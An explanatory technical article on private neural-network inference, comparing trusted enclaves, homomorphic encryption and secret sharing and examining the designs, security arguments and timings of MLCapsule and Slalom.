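# Private inference: hiding a neural network and its inputs from the machine that runs it, and the cost in time

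## The model owner, the user and the machine that runs the network

Private inference means running a trained neural network on a machine whose operator must not learn the network's weights, its input, or both. A neural network is a long arithmetic formula. The weights are the constants in that formula, set by training, and inference is computing its output for a given input. Ordinary inference needs the weights and the input in readable form in the machine's memory. Private inference either removes that need or keeps the readable numbers where the operator cannot reach them. It is slower than ordinary inference, sometimes slightly and sometimes by a factor of a thousand or more.

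Any inference involves three parties. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude developer Anthropic, lists them as the model owner, the data owner and the service provider. The model owner trained the network and wants to keep its weights secret, because anyone who can read them can copy them. The data owner, or user, has an input and wants the network's answer without showing the input or the answer to anyone else. The service provider, or host, is the machine that runs the network, together with whoever controls its operating system and hardware.

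### Whose machine it is

Hospitals already use models that run in the cloud. OpenAI (2026) announced ChatGPT for Healthcare in January 2026, with Boston Children's Hospital and Cedars-Sinai among the first customers. AdventHealth, a system of more than 50 hospitals, has since adopted it, and its physician advisors can use it to summarise patient charts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AdventHealth deploys ChatGPT for Healthcare*. Hospitals and health-software firms can also send text to the models from their own programs through OpenAI's programming interface (API). Other companies may own the machines behind the API. OpenAI's list of sub-processors (2026), updated in July 2026, names Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, Amazon and Cerebras as suppliers of its cloud infrastructure. The hospital is then the user, OpenAI is the model owner, and the host may belong to a company the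 hospital has never dealt with. OpenAI offers a business associate agreement, the contract on patient data used under US health-privacy law, and promises not to train on what hospitals share with ChatGPT for Healthcare. Terms like these limit what a company may do with a chart, but the chart is still readable to the machine that summarises it.

A company that ships its model to customers' own devices has the opposite problem, because customers may be able to extract the model. Apple builds hundreds of small models into its phones and computers, for tasks such as filtering text messages. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 model files from Apple's system images and two devices, and found readable weights in 368 of them. These weights came to about 370 MiB, but only 177 MiB passed a stricter test; the sampled values in the rest did not vary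 at all. Other developers' models are also exposed. Sun and colleagues, whose earlier figures *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites, found that 41% of apps with machine-learning models did not protect them at all, and that models could still be extracted from 66% of the protected apps.

Shipping the model to the user's device keeps the user's data there, avoids a round trip to a server, and lets the model work offline. But it also puts the model outside the boundary that its developer controls, as Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences for on-device AI.

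| Arrangement | Who owns the host | What the host must not learn |
|---|---|---|
| A company answers queries on its own servers | The model owner | The input |
| A company answers queries on rented servers | A third party | The input and the weights |
| A company ships its model to customers | The user | The weights |
| A user runs a network of their own on rented servers | A third party | The input and the weights |

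### Four goals

In *Slalom*, Tramèr and Boneh (2018) define protection as a set of exact conditions. They treat the server as one party, which may or may not own the model. Treating the host and the model owner as separate parties turns these conditions into four goals. In what follows, F is the network, x is the user's input and y = F(x) is the correct answer.

- *Input privacy*: the host learns nothing about x. This covers the answer too, since y would give away something about x.
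- *Model secrecy from the host*: the host learns nothing about F beyond such things as its approximate size.
- *Model secrecy from the user*: the user learns no more about F than the answer y reveals.
- *Integrity*: whatever the host does, the probability that the user accepts a wrong answer is below some small number t.

Integrity means that the user does not accept a wrong answer as correct. It does not guarantee an answer, since the host can always switch the machine off. Neither secrecy nor integrity guarantees the other. On a test device whose security protections they had bypassed, Agyemang and colleagues changed 16 bytes in the weight file of a model that predicts whom the user will contact or what they will do next. The model's answer changed on 7 of 8 test inputs. Hiding the weights would not by itself have revealed the edit to the user.

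The guarantee deliberately leaves out whatever the answer y itself reveals, which can be a lot. Suppose a model takes two numbers and returns w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. A user can work out b, w₁ and w₂ from the answers at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Real networks are much harder to solve, but *Privacy in Deep Learning* (Mireshghallah, Taram and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that recover a model's parameters by solving equations of this sort, and others that infer from a model's confidence scores whether a particular record was in its training data. A service on the owner's own servers is open to the same attacks, so *MLCapsule* (Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues, 2018), which puts an encrypted model on the user's own computer, treats them as a separate problem with separate defences.

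Designs also differ in which parts of the model they hide. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want to hide both the weights and the architecture, meaning the number, type and order of the layers. Hanzlik and colleagues assume the architecture is public and hide only the weights.

### Why ordinary encryption is not enough

*A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group under the Linux Foundation, distinguishes three states of data: at rest on a disk, in transit over a network, and in use by a processor. Ordinary encryption protects data well in the first two. A hospital can encrypt a chart before sending it, and the host can store it encrypted. But to run the neural network, the host has to decrypt the chart into memory and multiply it by the weights. Meanwhile, the operating system and anyone who administers it can read both the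 chart and the weights.

Ordinary encryption prevents useful arithmetic on the encrypted numbers. The ciphertexts of 4 and 2 look like random strings, and adding them gives another random string with no useful relation to 6. One solution is to shield the memory that holds the decrypted numbers. The other is to disguise the numbers in a way that still allows arithmetic, which is easy for some parts of a network and hard for others, depending on what each part computes.

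### Linear and non-linear layers

A neural network alternates between linear and non-linear layers. A linear layer multiplies its input by weights and adds up the products. A non-linear layer applies a simple function to each result or small group of results. The most common function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Without the non-linear layers, any stack of linear layers would be equivalent to a single one, and the network could represent very little.

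A small example: let the input be x = (4, 2), and let the weights W form two rows, (2, 1) and (1, −3). The linear layer gives

2·4 + 1·2 = 10
1·4 − 3·2 = −2

and ReLU turns (10, −2) into (10, 0), which goes on to the next linear layer.

That took four multiplications and two comparisons. The same kind of layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs needs a million multiplications but only a thousand comparisons. Convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights across an image, are also linear layers. Tramèr and Boneh found that non-linear steps took about 1.5% of the computation on a single processor thread in VGG16, a 2014 image classifier that many of the systems here use as a test case.

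Linear layers also satisfy W(a + b) = Wa + Wb, and nearly all these systems rely on this. One can split the input in two, put each piece through the layer, and add the results. This doesn't work for ReLU. ReLU(10) is 10, but splitting 10 into 13 and −3 gives ReLU(13) + ReLU(−3) = 13. It is therefore easy to disguise the linear layers, which take most of the network's computation, but hard to disguise the ReLUs, which take little.

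### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor whose memory the rest of the machine, including the operating system, cannot read or alter. By the Confidential Computing Consortium's definition, even system administrators and the owner of the hardware cannot see or change the data in use there, or change the code. In Intel SGX, the TEE on which researchers built most of the early systems, a program running in this protected state is called an enclave. SGX processors of the time reserved 128 MB for enclaves, of which about 90 MB remained for the program, according to Hanzlik and colleagues. The weights of the neural network VGG16 take up about 550 MB, too much to fit in that memory at once.

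Isolation covers only what is in that protected memory. To store data on the host's disk, an enclave seals it, which means encrypting it with a key that the processor derives from a hardware secret and the enclave's identity. Only the same enclave on the same machine can derive that key again. However, the host keeps the sealed file and can return an older copy, which matters if the file holds a count of the queries a customer has paid for. To detect this, the enclave needs an additional mechanism, such as a hardware counter.

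Attestation lets a remote party, either the model owner or the user, check that an enclave is genuine and what code it runs before sending it a secret. The remote party opens a secure channel and sends a fresh challenge. The trusted hardware gathers evidence of which code is running and signs it together with the challenge. The remote party then checks the signature, compares the evidence with the values it expects, and confirms that the reply contains its challenge, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The owner releases the key to the weights, or the user sends the input, only after these checks.

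According to the Confidential Computing Consortium, using a TEE still requires trust in at least two parties, the maker of the hardware and whoever is responsible for the code inside the TEE. The guarantee also assumes that running times, power use and patterns of memory access reveal nothing, and researchers have repeatedly broken that assumption on SGX. If it holds, a TEE is the most complete of the tools. Among the approaches that Tramèr and Boneh compared in 2018, only running the entire network inside a TEE met all four goals. Confidential GPUs extend the same protection to the processors that run today's large models.

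### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption protects the input with mathematics, so the user doesn't have to trust a chip maker. The user encrypts the input with a key they never share, and the host adds and multiplies the ciphertexts without decrypting them. With the weights above, the host receives encryptions of 4 and 2, multiplies them by 2 and 1, and adds the results to get an encryption of 10, which only the user can decrypt. Each ciphertext has thousands of positions, or slots, and one operation acts on all of them at once.

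Every operation adds a little noise to the ciphertext, and multiplying two ciphertexts adds much more. If the noise grows too large, decryption fails. Designers therefore limit the multiplicative depth, the length of the longest chain of multiplications that depend on one another. ReLU involves a comparison, which additions and multiplications alone cannot reproduce exactly. Designers usually replace it with a low-degree polynomial, such as the square of the input, which changes the network and can reduce accuracy.

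Homomorphic encryption keeps the user's input private from the host. The host usually holds the weights in readable form, so the method suits a model owner who runs its own servers. Homomorphic encryption does not provide integrity on its own because, as the Confidential Computing Consortium notes, it does not show that the host carried out the right computation.

The security of most of these schemes depends on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The schemes usually rely on a structured version called Ring-LWE. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a quantum algorithm that attacks some versions of Ring-LWE far faster than earlier methods as the problem grows. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) puts the attack far out of practical reach against the US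 encryption standards, and Anthropic found no improvement for ordinary computers. Encrypted inference is therefore no easier to break today. But the algorithm's advantage grows with a size parameter that is 256 in the US standards and typically in the thousands in homomorphic schemes, so those schemes need a separate security estimate.

### Secret sharing

Secret sharing splits a number into random-looking parts held by different parties, who can recover the number only by combining them. For example, x = (4, 2) can be split into (9, −5) for one party and (−5, 7) for the other. Each party puts its part through the linear layer. The results, (13, 24) and (−3, −26), add up to (10, −2), as before, and neither party has seen x. Real systems calculate modulo a large fixed number, which makes each part uniformly random on its own.

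The example is simpler than practice in that both parties knew the weights. When only the model owner knows them, the parties need an additional protocol for the multiplication. They always need one for ReLU, because its output depends on the sign of a number that neither party can see. These protocols are a form of secure multi-party computation. They require the parties to send messages back and forth, so inference time depends partly on the speed of the connection between them. The privacy lasts only as long as the parties do not combine their parts. When the parties are the user and the model owner, each has a good reason to keep its part secret.

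The two cryptographic methods can be combined. *CryptoGen* (2026), a system for private text generation, uses homomorphic encryption for the linear layers, which the server can compute alone, and multi-party computation for the non-linear ones. The parties convert ciphertexts into shares between the two kinds of layer, as in much earlier work. *Decision-Aware Quadratic ReLU Replacement for HE-Friendly Inference* (2026) traces the purely homomorphic approach back to CryptoNets, which uses a network suited to homomorphic encryption, and the combined approach back to Gazelle, which mixes methods to keep the non-linear steps.

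### Measuring the cost

Latency is the time from sending one input to receiving its result. Throughput is the number of inputs processed per second or, for a model that writes text, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it outputs per second. Batch size is the number of inputs that go through the network in one pass. Time per image is the time of the pass divided by the batch size.

Suppose a pass takes 40 ms plus 2 ms for each image in it. Processing images one at a time takes 42 ms per image, or about 24 images per second. A batch of 32 takes 40 + 32 × 2 = 104 ms, which is 3.25 ms per image, or about 308 images per second. But every user now waits at least 104 ms, and longer if the host has to wait for the batch to fill.

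The overhead factor is the time with protection divided by the time without it. If protection adds a fixed 60 ms to each pass in this example, the factor is 102 / 42, or about 2.4, for a single image, and 164 / 104, or about 1.6, for the batch of 32. Because the factor depends on batch size, an overhead figure is hard to interpret without it.

Some systems also do part of their work in an offline phase, before the input arrives, and the rest in an online phase afterward. A latency that counts only the online phase can be short even when the total work is large. Speed comparisons need to name the baseline hardware. Tramèr and Boneh estimated that an unprotected GPU had at least 50 times the throughput of an SGX enclave running the same network, so a system ten times as fast as the enclave is still at least five times slower than the GPU.

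## MLCapsule: an encrypted model on the user's own computer

MLCapsule runs the network on the user's own computer. Hanzlik and colleagues circulated the design in 2018 and published it at a workshop in 2021. The provider ships the trained network to its customers, who can run it offline. The input never leaves the user's computer, so it stays private without the slowdown that input privacy causes in server-based systems. Integrity hardly matters, since users who falsified answers would be deceiving themselves. The hard part is keeping the weights secret from the user, who administers the machine and has good reason to look for them.

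The provider also wants to charge for use of the model, but a customer with a plain copy could run it without limit. Hanzlik and colleagues cite Google's image-analysis service, which cost $1.50 per 1,000 queries. They wanted a customer with the encrypted model to be able to do exactly what a customer of an online API can do, which is send inputs, get answers and pay for them.

### Setup

Two programs run on the user's computer. The provider writes the enclave program, which will hold the weights. The service app, an ordinary program, starts the enclave and handles its files. The user can write the service app or get it from the provider or anyone they trust. Setup has four steps.

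1. The user reads the enclave program's code if they wish, and the service app loads it into an SGX enclave.
2. The enclave generates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one in protected memory. The hardware's attestation covers both the program and the public key.
3. The provider checks the attestation and encrypts the weights with that public key. It can check the customer's account and payment at the same time.
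4. The enclave decrypts the weights and seals them. The service app stores the sealed file on disk.

The attestation has to cover the public key, because otherwise a customer could send their own key with a genuine attestation and decrypt the weights when they arrive. After step 4, the computer no longer needs a network connection.

The user does not have to trust the provider's claim that the enclave keeps their input private. An SGX enclave cannot make system calls, as Hartono, Brito and Fetzer explain in *CRISP* (2024), a system for protecting stored data. Any message to the provider would have to pass through the service app, which the user controls. Hanzlik and colleagues call this perfect privacy, because even an adversary with unlimited computing power learns nothing from data it never receives. They also suggest that a provider could hide the architecture as well as the weights, using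 tools that conceal an enclave's code, but users could then no longer inspect the code that handles their data.

### Inference

To classify an image, the user gives it to the service app, which starts the enclave and passes in the image and the sealed file. The enclave can first decide whether to answer at all, for example by checking how many queries the customer has left. It then works through the network one layer at a time, because a large network's weights do not fit in protected memory. For each layer, the enclave

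- allocates memory,
- copies the layer's sealed weights into the enclave,
- unseals them,
- runs the ordinary layer computation on the unsealed weights and the readable input, and
- frees the memory.

At the end, the enclave returns the answer and seals its updated state, including the query count, for the service app to store. The input is readable throughout, so the arithmetic is the same as in plain inference, including ReLU and max-pooling, and the network needs no retraining. But the enclave has to unseal all the weights again for every query.

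### What the customer can learn about the weights

Hanzlik and colleagues define *model secrecy* as a game between a challenger and an adversary who plays the customer. The challenger trains a model and shows its architecture to the adversary, who replies with a setup request containing an attestation and a public key. The challenger then secretly chooses one of two worlds.

In the real world, the adversary receives the encrypted weights, and its queries go through the enclave. In the simulated world, a program that has never seen the weights makes up a ciphertext, and the model itself answers the queries, as it would behind an API. The adversary can ask as many queries as it likes and must then guess which world it is in. The design is secure if, for every efficient adversary,

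| Pr[guess "real" in the real world] − Pr[guess "real" in the simulated world] |

is negligible, meaning too small to matter at normal key lengths. An adversary that cannot tell the two worlds apart has learned nothing from the ciphertext that it could not have learned from an API, since in the simulated world the ciphertext contains nothing.

The proof starts in the real world and changes it in small steps until it becomes the simulated one.

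1. Stop the game if the adversary presents a valid attestation without having run the enclave program. This almost never happens, because it would mean forging the hardware's signature. In every remaining case the private key exists only inside the enclave.
2. Answer queries from the model directly instead of through the enclave. The answers are the same, so the adversary notices nothing.
3. Replace the encrypted weights with an encryption of zero. Nothing in the game uses the contents of the ciphertext any more, and the adversary has no key. If it could notice the swap, it could break the encryption.
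4. The challenger can now produce everything the adversary sees without encrypting the weights, which is the simulated world.

The adversary's advantage is therefore at most its chance of forging an attestation plus its chance of breaking the encryption. The argument is short because it assumes ideal hardware and shows only that MLCapsule is as safe as an API.

The theorem does not cover customers who alter the ciphertext. The adversary in the game chooses inputs but always runs the enclave on the ciphertext that the provider sent. A real customer could give the enclave altered ciphertexts and might learn something this way, because the kind of encryption security that the proof assumes does not rule it out. Sealing narrows this gap, because SGX authenticates sealed files and the enclave can reject one that has been changed. The game also sets no limit on queries, so the theorem does not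 guarantee that the provider is paid.

Side channels, such as running times and patterns of memory access, are outside it too. If the enclave's code branches at each ReLU, a customer who can observe the branches learns the sign of each intermediate value, which depends on the weights. Code that follows the same path whatever the data avoids this. *Privado* (2018), a system for running networks in SGX, found the overhead negligible because networks have few branches that depend on the input. Flaws in the processor are harder to deal with. After the Foreshadow attack of 2018, Hanzlik and colleagues wrote that nobody should use the generation of SGX on which they had built their prototype.

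### Counting queries on the customer's machine

During setup the provider gives the enclave a limit, say 1,000 queries. The enclave adds one to a counter for every answer and returns an error once the count reaches the limit. The provider sends the weights to each customer only once, so a customer who starts a fresh enclave to reset the counter would have no model to run in it.

However, the counter is stored in the sealed file on the customer's disk. A customer can mount a rollback attack by copying this file just after setup, using up the 1,000 queries, and restarting the enclave from the old copy, which resets the counter to zero. *Rollbaccine* (2025) describes the same attack against a limit on password guesses. It also explains that the enclave cannot detect the attack because its memory is empty after a restart, so a rollback looks just like recovery from an ordinary crash.

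Hanzlik and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point to existing solutions. The usual one is a monotonic counter, a hardware counter that can only go up. Each time the enclave saves its state, it raises the counter and writes the new value into the sealed file. On restart, it compares the value in the file with the counter and stops if the file's value is lower. Intel offered such counters to SGX programs for protecting offline storage against replay and for enforcing policies based on counts, both of which MLCapsule needs.

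They were slow, though, and they wore out. Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *ROTE*, found that raising an SGX counter took 80 to 250 ms, depending on the computer, and that about 1.05 million writes made the counter memory unusable. At one write per query and Google's price, that is about $1,600 worth of queries. Reinstalling Intel's platform software or removing the computer's BIOS battery deleted all the counters. Hartono and colleagues compare them with some alternatives:

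| Counter | Time per write | Number of writes |
|---|---|---|
| SGX's own counter | 80–250 ms | 1.05 million |
| Trusted Platform Module, a separate security chip | about 25 ms | 0.3–1.4 million |
| Replay-protected flash memory | about 20 ms | about 4.3 billion |
| ROTE, with four servers | 1–3 ms | unlimited |

The timings for MLCapsule don't include counter writes. One SGX write per query would add 7 to 22% to its 1,145 ms for VGG-16. An enclave could save time by writing once every ten queries, but a customer could then roll back as many as ten queries at a time. The fastest option, ROTE, keeps each enclave's counter on several other machines, so an attacker has to reset all of them. It suits a company with a group of servers, but a single customer would have to stay connected to machines that somebody else runs and could no longer use the model offline.

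A counter can also fail if the enclave checks it only at startup. SGX lets the host start any number of copies of the same enclave program, and all of them can unseal the same file. A customer could start five copies while the counter still reads zero, then use 1,000 queries on each. To prevent this, the enclave must raise and check the hardware counter before every answer. Once one copy answers, the counter is ahead of the other copies' own counts, so they stop.

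Some designers have missed this. Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026) examined 72 SGX applications in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* and found 14 vulnerable to copying. Three of these already used a monotonic counter against rollback. MLCapsule was not among the 72.

Hanzlik and colleagues also describe a way to charge per query. The user sends the provider a cryptographic hash of the input, a short fingerprint that normally does not reveal it. The provider signs the hash and charges for it, and the enclave answers only if the signature matches the input. Rolling back the enclave doesn't give the user new answers for free, because an old signature works only for an input whose answer the user already has. But the user has to contact the provider for every query, and the provider learns when each one happens. If the input comes from a short list, the provider can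 also identify it by hashing every item and comparing.

### Three defences inside the enclave

A model's owner can watch for suspicious queries when users query it through an API, but not when the model runs on somebody else's computer or computes on encrypted inputs. MLCapsule's enclave processes the input in readable form, so it can run the checks itself without revealing anything to the provider. Hanzlik and colleagues tested three such checks.

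The quickest counters attempts to infer from confidence scores which records were in the training data. Networks tend to be more confident about those records, so the enclave blurs confident answers more than uncertain ones. Let P be the list of probabilities that the network gives to the classes, |P| the number of classes, and η(P) the entropy, which is low when the network is confident:

η(P) = −Σ Pᵢ log Pᵢ
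α = 1 − η(P) / log |P|
P′ = (1 − cα)P + cαT

T is the share of each class in the training data, and c, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the defence. With two equally common classes and c = 0.5, an answer of 99% becomes about 76%, while 60% stays at about 60%. On VGG-16, trained on a set of small photographs with 100 classes, the attacker's score (AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) fell from 0.97 to almost 0.5 as c approached 0.5. The defence added 0.026 ms and left the predicted class unchanged, but it made the probabilities less informative. The test covered only one attack, which uses the entropy of the answers.

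Another check detects specially crafted images sent to a network to find out how it was built, including its filter sizes and training procedure. Hanzlik and colleagues trained a small network to recognise these images, using 4,500 crafted ones and 4,500 ordinary handwritten digits. It classified all 1,000 test images correctly and took 0.832 ms per image. But the attack's images were not disguised, and Hanzlik and colleagues expect a stealthier version to be much harder to detect. The check is also less useful here than on a server, since MLCapsule treats the architecture as public.

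The third defence, Prada, by Juuti and colleagues, tries to detect customers who use the model's answers to train a copy of it. It keeps a set of past queries and adds a new query only if it is far enough from those already in the set. The set grows steadily with ordinary use, but most of an attacker's artificial queries are not added. Prada has to compare every new query with the whole set. Hanzlik and colleagues assumed a set of 3,000 images, about what 5,000 ordinary queries would produce.

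| Images | Prada in the enclave | Prada outside | Overhead factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 28×28 | 35 ms | 2.6 ms | 13.5 |
| Small colour photographs, 32×32 | 38 ms | 10.1 ms | 3.8 |
| Traffic signs, 215×215 | 2,200 ms | 440 ms | 5 |

Two of the three defences add negligible overhead, but Prada takes almost twice as long on the traffic signs as a whole VGG-16 classification, although Hanzlik and colleagues describe the overhead of all three as negligible. Even at one byte per colour value, 3,000 of these images take up about 416 MB, several times the protected memory. Prada is also vulnerable to rollback. Its set of past queries has to survive restarts, so a customer who restores an old sealed file erases the record of later queries and rolls back the query count.

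### Timings

Hanzlik and colleagues wrote their prototype in C++ on top of Slalom's code and ran it on a desktop PC with an Intel Core i7-6700 processor. They compared it with the same layers run outside the enclave on the same machine, averaging over 100 runs. All convolutions used 3×3 filters.

| Network or layer | In the enclave | Outside | Overhead factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 1,145 ms | 736 ms | 1.6 |
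| MobileNet | 427 ms | 197 ms | 2.2 |
| Convolution, 64×224×224 | 80 ms | 66 ms | 1.2 |
| Convolution, 128×112×112 | 70 ms | 63 ms | 1.1 |
| Convolution, 256×56×56 | 55 ms | 54 ms | 1.0 |
| Convolution, 512×28×28 | 61 ms | 51 ms | 1.2 |
| Convolution, 512×14×14 | 30 ms | 13 ms | 2.3 |

Depthwise separable convolutions, which MobileNet uses to reduce computation, took 1.0 to 1.5 times as long inside the enclave as outside it. Dense layers took 12 to 25 times as long when the compiler optimised the code (the -O3 setting), and about 2.4 to 3.7 times as long without optimisation.

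| Dense layer | In the enclave, optimised | Outside, optimised | Extra time | In the enclave, not optimised | Outside, not optimised | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256×256 | 0.23 ms | 0.02 ms | 0.21 ms | 0.40 ms | 0.16 ms | 0.24 ms |
| 1024×1024 | 4.0 ms | 0.24 ms | 3.8 ms | 6.6 ms | 2.5 ms | 4.1 ms |
| 2048×2048 | 26.9 ms | 1.1 ms | 25.9 ms | 37.1 ms | 10.2 ms | 27.0 ms |
| 4096×4096 | 96.8 ms | 4.6 ms | 92.2 ms | 128.4 ms | 40.8 ms | 87.6 ms |

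The extra time is almost the same with and without optimisation. Optimisation makes the multiplication about nine times faster for the largest layer, but barely speeds up the copying and unsealing. The same extra 90 ms or so is therefore a slowdown by a factor of 3 without optimisation and 21 with it. Hanzlik and colleagues suspected something similar, that the compiler does better with code that does not call SGX's libraries.

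Dense layers slow down the most because the enclave decrypts four bytes for each weight and then uses that weight in only one multiplication. A convolution reuses its weights at every position. The 512×14×14 convolution has about 2.4 million weights and uses each one 196 times. The 512×28×28 convolution has the same number of weights but uses each one 784 times, so its slowdown factor is 1.2 instead of 2.3.

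### Unsealing and the memory limit

In the largest dense layer, the enclave handled 64 MB of weights in about 92 ms, or roughly 0.7 GB per second, which is slow for a processor of this kind. Harnik, Tsfadia and colleagues (2018), in *Securing the Storage Data Path with SGX Enclaves*, tested AES-GCM, the encryption SGX uses for sealing, on processors of the same generation. The library in Intel's SGX development kit reached only about 43% of normal speed, because by default it did not use the processor's built-in encryption instructions. Another library reached about 96%, or 5 GB per second, on large buffers. Copying arrays of more than 64 KB into the enclave was also slow. So better code could probably have cut MLCapsule's unsealing time considerably.

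An early version of the 4096×4096 layer took about 1 s. Its weights take up 4 × 4096 × 4096 bytes, or 64 MB, and the enclave needed another 64 MB to hold the sealed copy while decrypting it. The total exceeded the 90 MB available, so the computer kept swapping memory in and out of the enclave. Hanzlik and colleagues then sealed the weights in 2 MB chunks. The enclave copies in one chunk, decrypts it into its place in the matrix, and reuses the same buffers for the next. This takes about 4 MB on top of the matrix itself, and it cut the time to 0.097 s. (The workshop version prints this as 0.097 ms, but its table gives 96.823 ms.) MLCapsule uses chunks only for layers with more than 48 MB of weights, which in VGG-16 are the first two dense layers.

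The first of these has 392 MB of weights, more than four times the protected memory. Even in chunks, loading them at 0.7 GB per second would take more than half a second, which is hard to reconcile with the reported overhead of only 409 ms for all of VGG-16. *Memory-Efficient Deep Learning Inference in Trusted Execution Environments* (Truong, Gallagher and colleagues, 2021) timed the same layer on a newer server processor. It took 1.131 s in the enclave, about as long as MLCapsule's entire VGG-16, and 0.028 s outside. Loading the weights accounted for the whole difference. Truong and colleagues used SGX's own memory swapping instead of sealed files, but both methods have to decrypt all 392 MB. The source of the discrepancy is unclear because Hanzlik and colleagues report only totals for whole networks. Their overhead factor of 1.6 is probably at the low end for a full-size VGG-16. MobileNet's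 total, by contrast, is higher than the layer timings suggest, since its overall factor of 2.2 exceeds that of every depthwise separable layer Hanzlik and colleagues timed.

Truong and colleagues also measured how much an unmodified neural-network program slows down in an enclave. VGG-16 took 5.4 times as long as outside with 168 MB of protected memory, and 26.7 times as long with 28 MB, mostly because convolutions rearrange their input into a much larger table that no longer fits in that memory. They reduced the factors to 2.1 and 1.1 by processing the input in slices and shrinking the weights of the dense layers. Storing the weights as 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, which MLCapsule could also do, halved the data to decrypt and left accuracy at 70.4%.

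More protected memory would remove most of the problem. *Ascend-CC* (2024), a design for Huawei's AI accelerators, decrypts the model before the first inference and keeps it in the accelerator's memory, so later queries don't have to repeat the decryption. MLCapsule could also reduce the time per image by unsealing once for several images, but a customer at a PC usually has only one.

MLCapsule's slowdown factors all compare code inside an enclave with the same code outside it on the same processor. Hanzlik and colleagues give no GPU baseline. The slowdown would be much larger than 1.6 times for a customer with a graphics card or a provider choosing between MLCapsule and its own servers.

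### SGX on personal computers since 2018

Hanzlik and colleagues expected every PC with an Intel processor to have SGX eventually, but Intel dropped it from newer desktop processors and kept it for servers, as Briongos and colleagues note. Older PCs still have it, but much of the support is gone. The prototype ran on Linux, where Intel's SGX development kit has had no monotonic counters since version 2.9, according to Intel's support article *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)*. The Windows version kept them, but Intel expects to end service updates for its SGX software on Windows by the end of 2026. MLCapsule's remote attestation used an Intel signature scheme called EPID, and Intel shut down its EPID attestation service on April 2, 2025.

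The memory limit has nearly disappeared on servers. Intel sells processors that give multi-socket machines up to 1 TB of protected memory, enough for more than a thousand copies of VGG-16's weights. Hanzlik and colleagues designed MLCapsule to work on any hardware that offers isolation and attestation, so it does not depend on SGX. But a provider that wanted to ship models to people's own computers today would need those computers to have such hardware.

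## Slalom: an enclave that sends masked arithmetic to a GPU

MLCapsule's enclave does all the arithmetic, although its protected memory is too small for the weights. Slalom, which Tramèr and Boneh designed in 2018, keeps only a small part of the arithmetic in the enclave and sends the rest to an ordinary GPU in the same machine. MLCapsule hides the weights from the user, who owns the machine, whereas Slalom hides the user's input from the company that owns the machine and runs the model.

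### Dividing the work

The GPU runs the linear layers, and the enclave runs the non-linear ones, such as ReLU and max-pooling. The host controls the GPU, so it can read whatever the GPU receives and change whatever the GPU returns. The enclave therefore has to hide the input of every linear layer and check every result. Offloading a layer saves time only if these two steps together take less time than running the layer in the enclave.

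This requirement rules out homomorphic encryption, which Tramèr and Boneh found slower than computing the layer in the enclave. The GPU also has to be close to the enclave, because the two exchange data at every linear layer, more than 50 MB in total for one VGG-16 image.

The user first checks the enclave's attestation and sends the input over a secure channel. For each linear layer,

1. the enclave adds a random mask to the layer's input and sends the sum to the GPU,
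2. the GPU multiplies the masked input by the weights and returns the result,
3. the enclave subtracts the effect of the mask, which it worked out beforehand,
4. the enclave checks the result and stops if it is wrong, and
5. the enclave applies the ReLU or pooling step, which gives the input for the next linear layer.

### Masking a linear layer

Let f be a linear layer, x its input, and r a list of random numbers as long as x. Because f is linear,

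f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r)

The enclave sends x + r to the GPU, receives f(x + r), and subtracts f(r) to get f(x). All arithmetic is modulo a prime p, so numbers wrap around to stay between 0 and p − 1.

In this example, p = 17, the layer has one output and weights W = (2, 5), the input is x = (3, 4), and the mask is r = (10, 6).

| Step | Calculation | Modulo 17 |
|---|---|---|
| The enclave computes f(r) in advance | 2·10 + 5·6 = 50 | 16 |
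| The enclave masks the input | (3 + 10, 4 + 6) | (13, 10) |
| The GPU computes f(x + r) | 2·13 + 5·10 = 76 | 8 |
| The enclave subtracts f(r) | 8 − 16 = −8 | 9 |

The direct calculation gives 2·3 + 5·4 = 26, which is also 9 modulo 17.

The host sees (13, 10) and 8. The first masked number is 13, but the first input could be anything from 0 to 16, because exactly one mask turns each possible input into 13, and all masks are equally likely. The host learns nothing about x from 13, even with unlimited computing power. This cipher is called the one-time pad. In practice the enclave generates its masks from a short secret seed, so the guarantee also depends on the quality of the random number generator.

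Each mask can safely be used for only one input. Suppose the enclave reused r = (10, 6) for a second input, (5, 4). The host would receive (15, 10), subtract the earlier (13, 10), and get (2, 0), revealing that the two inputs differ only in their first number, by 2.

### Turning decimals into whole numbers

Weights and inputs are decimals, but exact masking needs whole numbers modulo p, so Slalom multiplies each value by 2⁸ = 256 and rounds it. A weight of 0.4 becomes 102 and an input of 1.5 becomes 384. The enclave divides their product, 39,168, by 256 to remove the extra factor of 256. The result, 153, represents 153/256, or about 0.598, instead of 0.6.

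The prime must be large enough that true results never wrap around. In the small example, 26 wrapped to 9, which the next layer could not use. Slalom uses p = 2²⁴ − 3, or 16,777,213, which is larger than any value in the networks that Tramèr and Boneh tested. It is also small enough for 32-bit floating-point numbers, which represent whole numbers exactly up to 2²⁴ and are fast to process. But masked values can fall anywhere below p, so the GPU has to multiply them in slower 64-bit arithmetic.

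Rounding lowered accuracy slightly on the standard ImageNet test of photographs, from 71.0% to 70.6% for VGG-16, from 70.7% to 70.5% for MobileNet, and from 76.9% to 76.4% for ResNet-50.

### Preparing the masks

Slalom's enclave computes f(r) for every layer in an offline phase, before the input arrives. It cannot use the GPU for this, because the host would then learn r. Computing f(r) takes the same multiplications as computing f(x), so preparing the masks for one image is about as much work for the enclave as running the whole network on that image.

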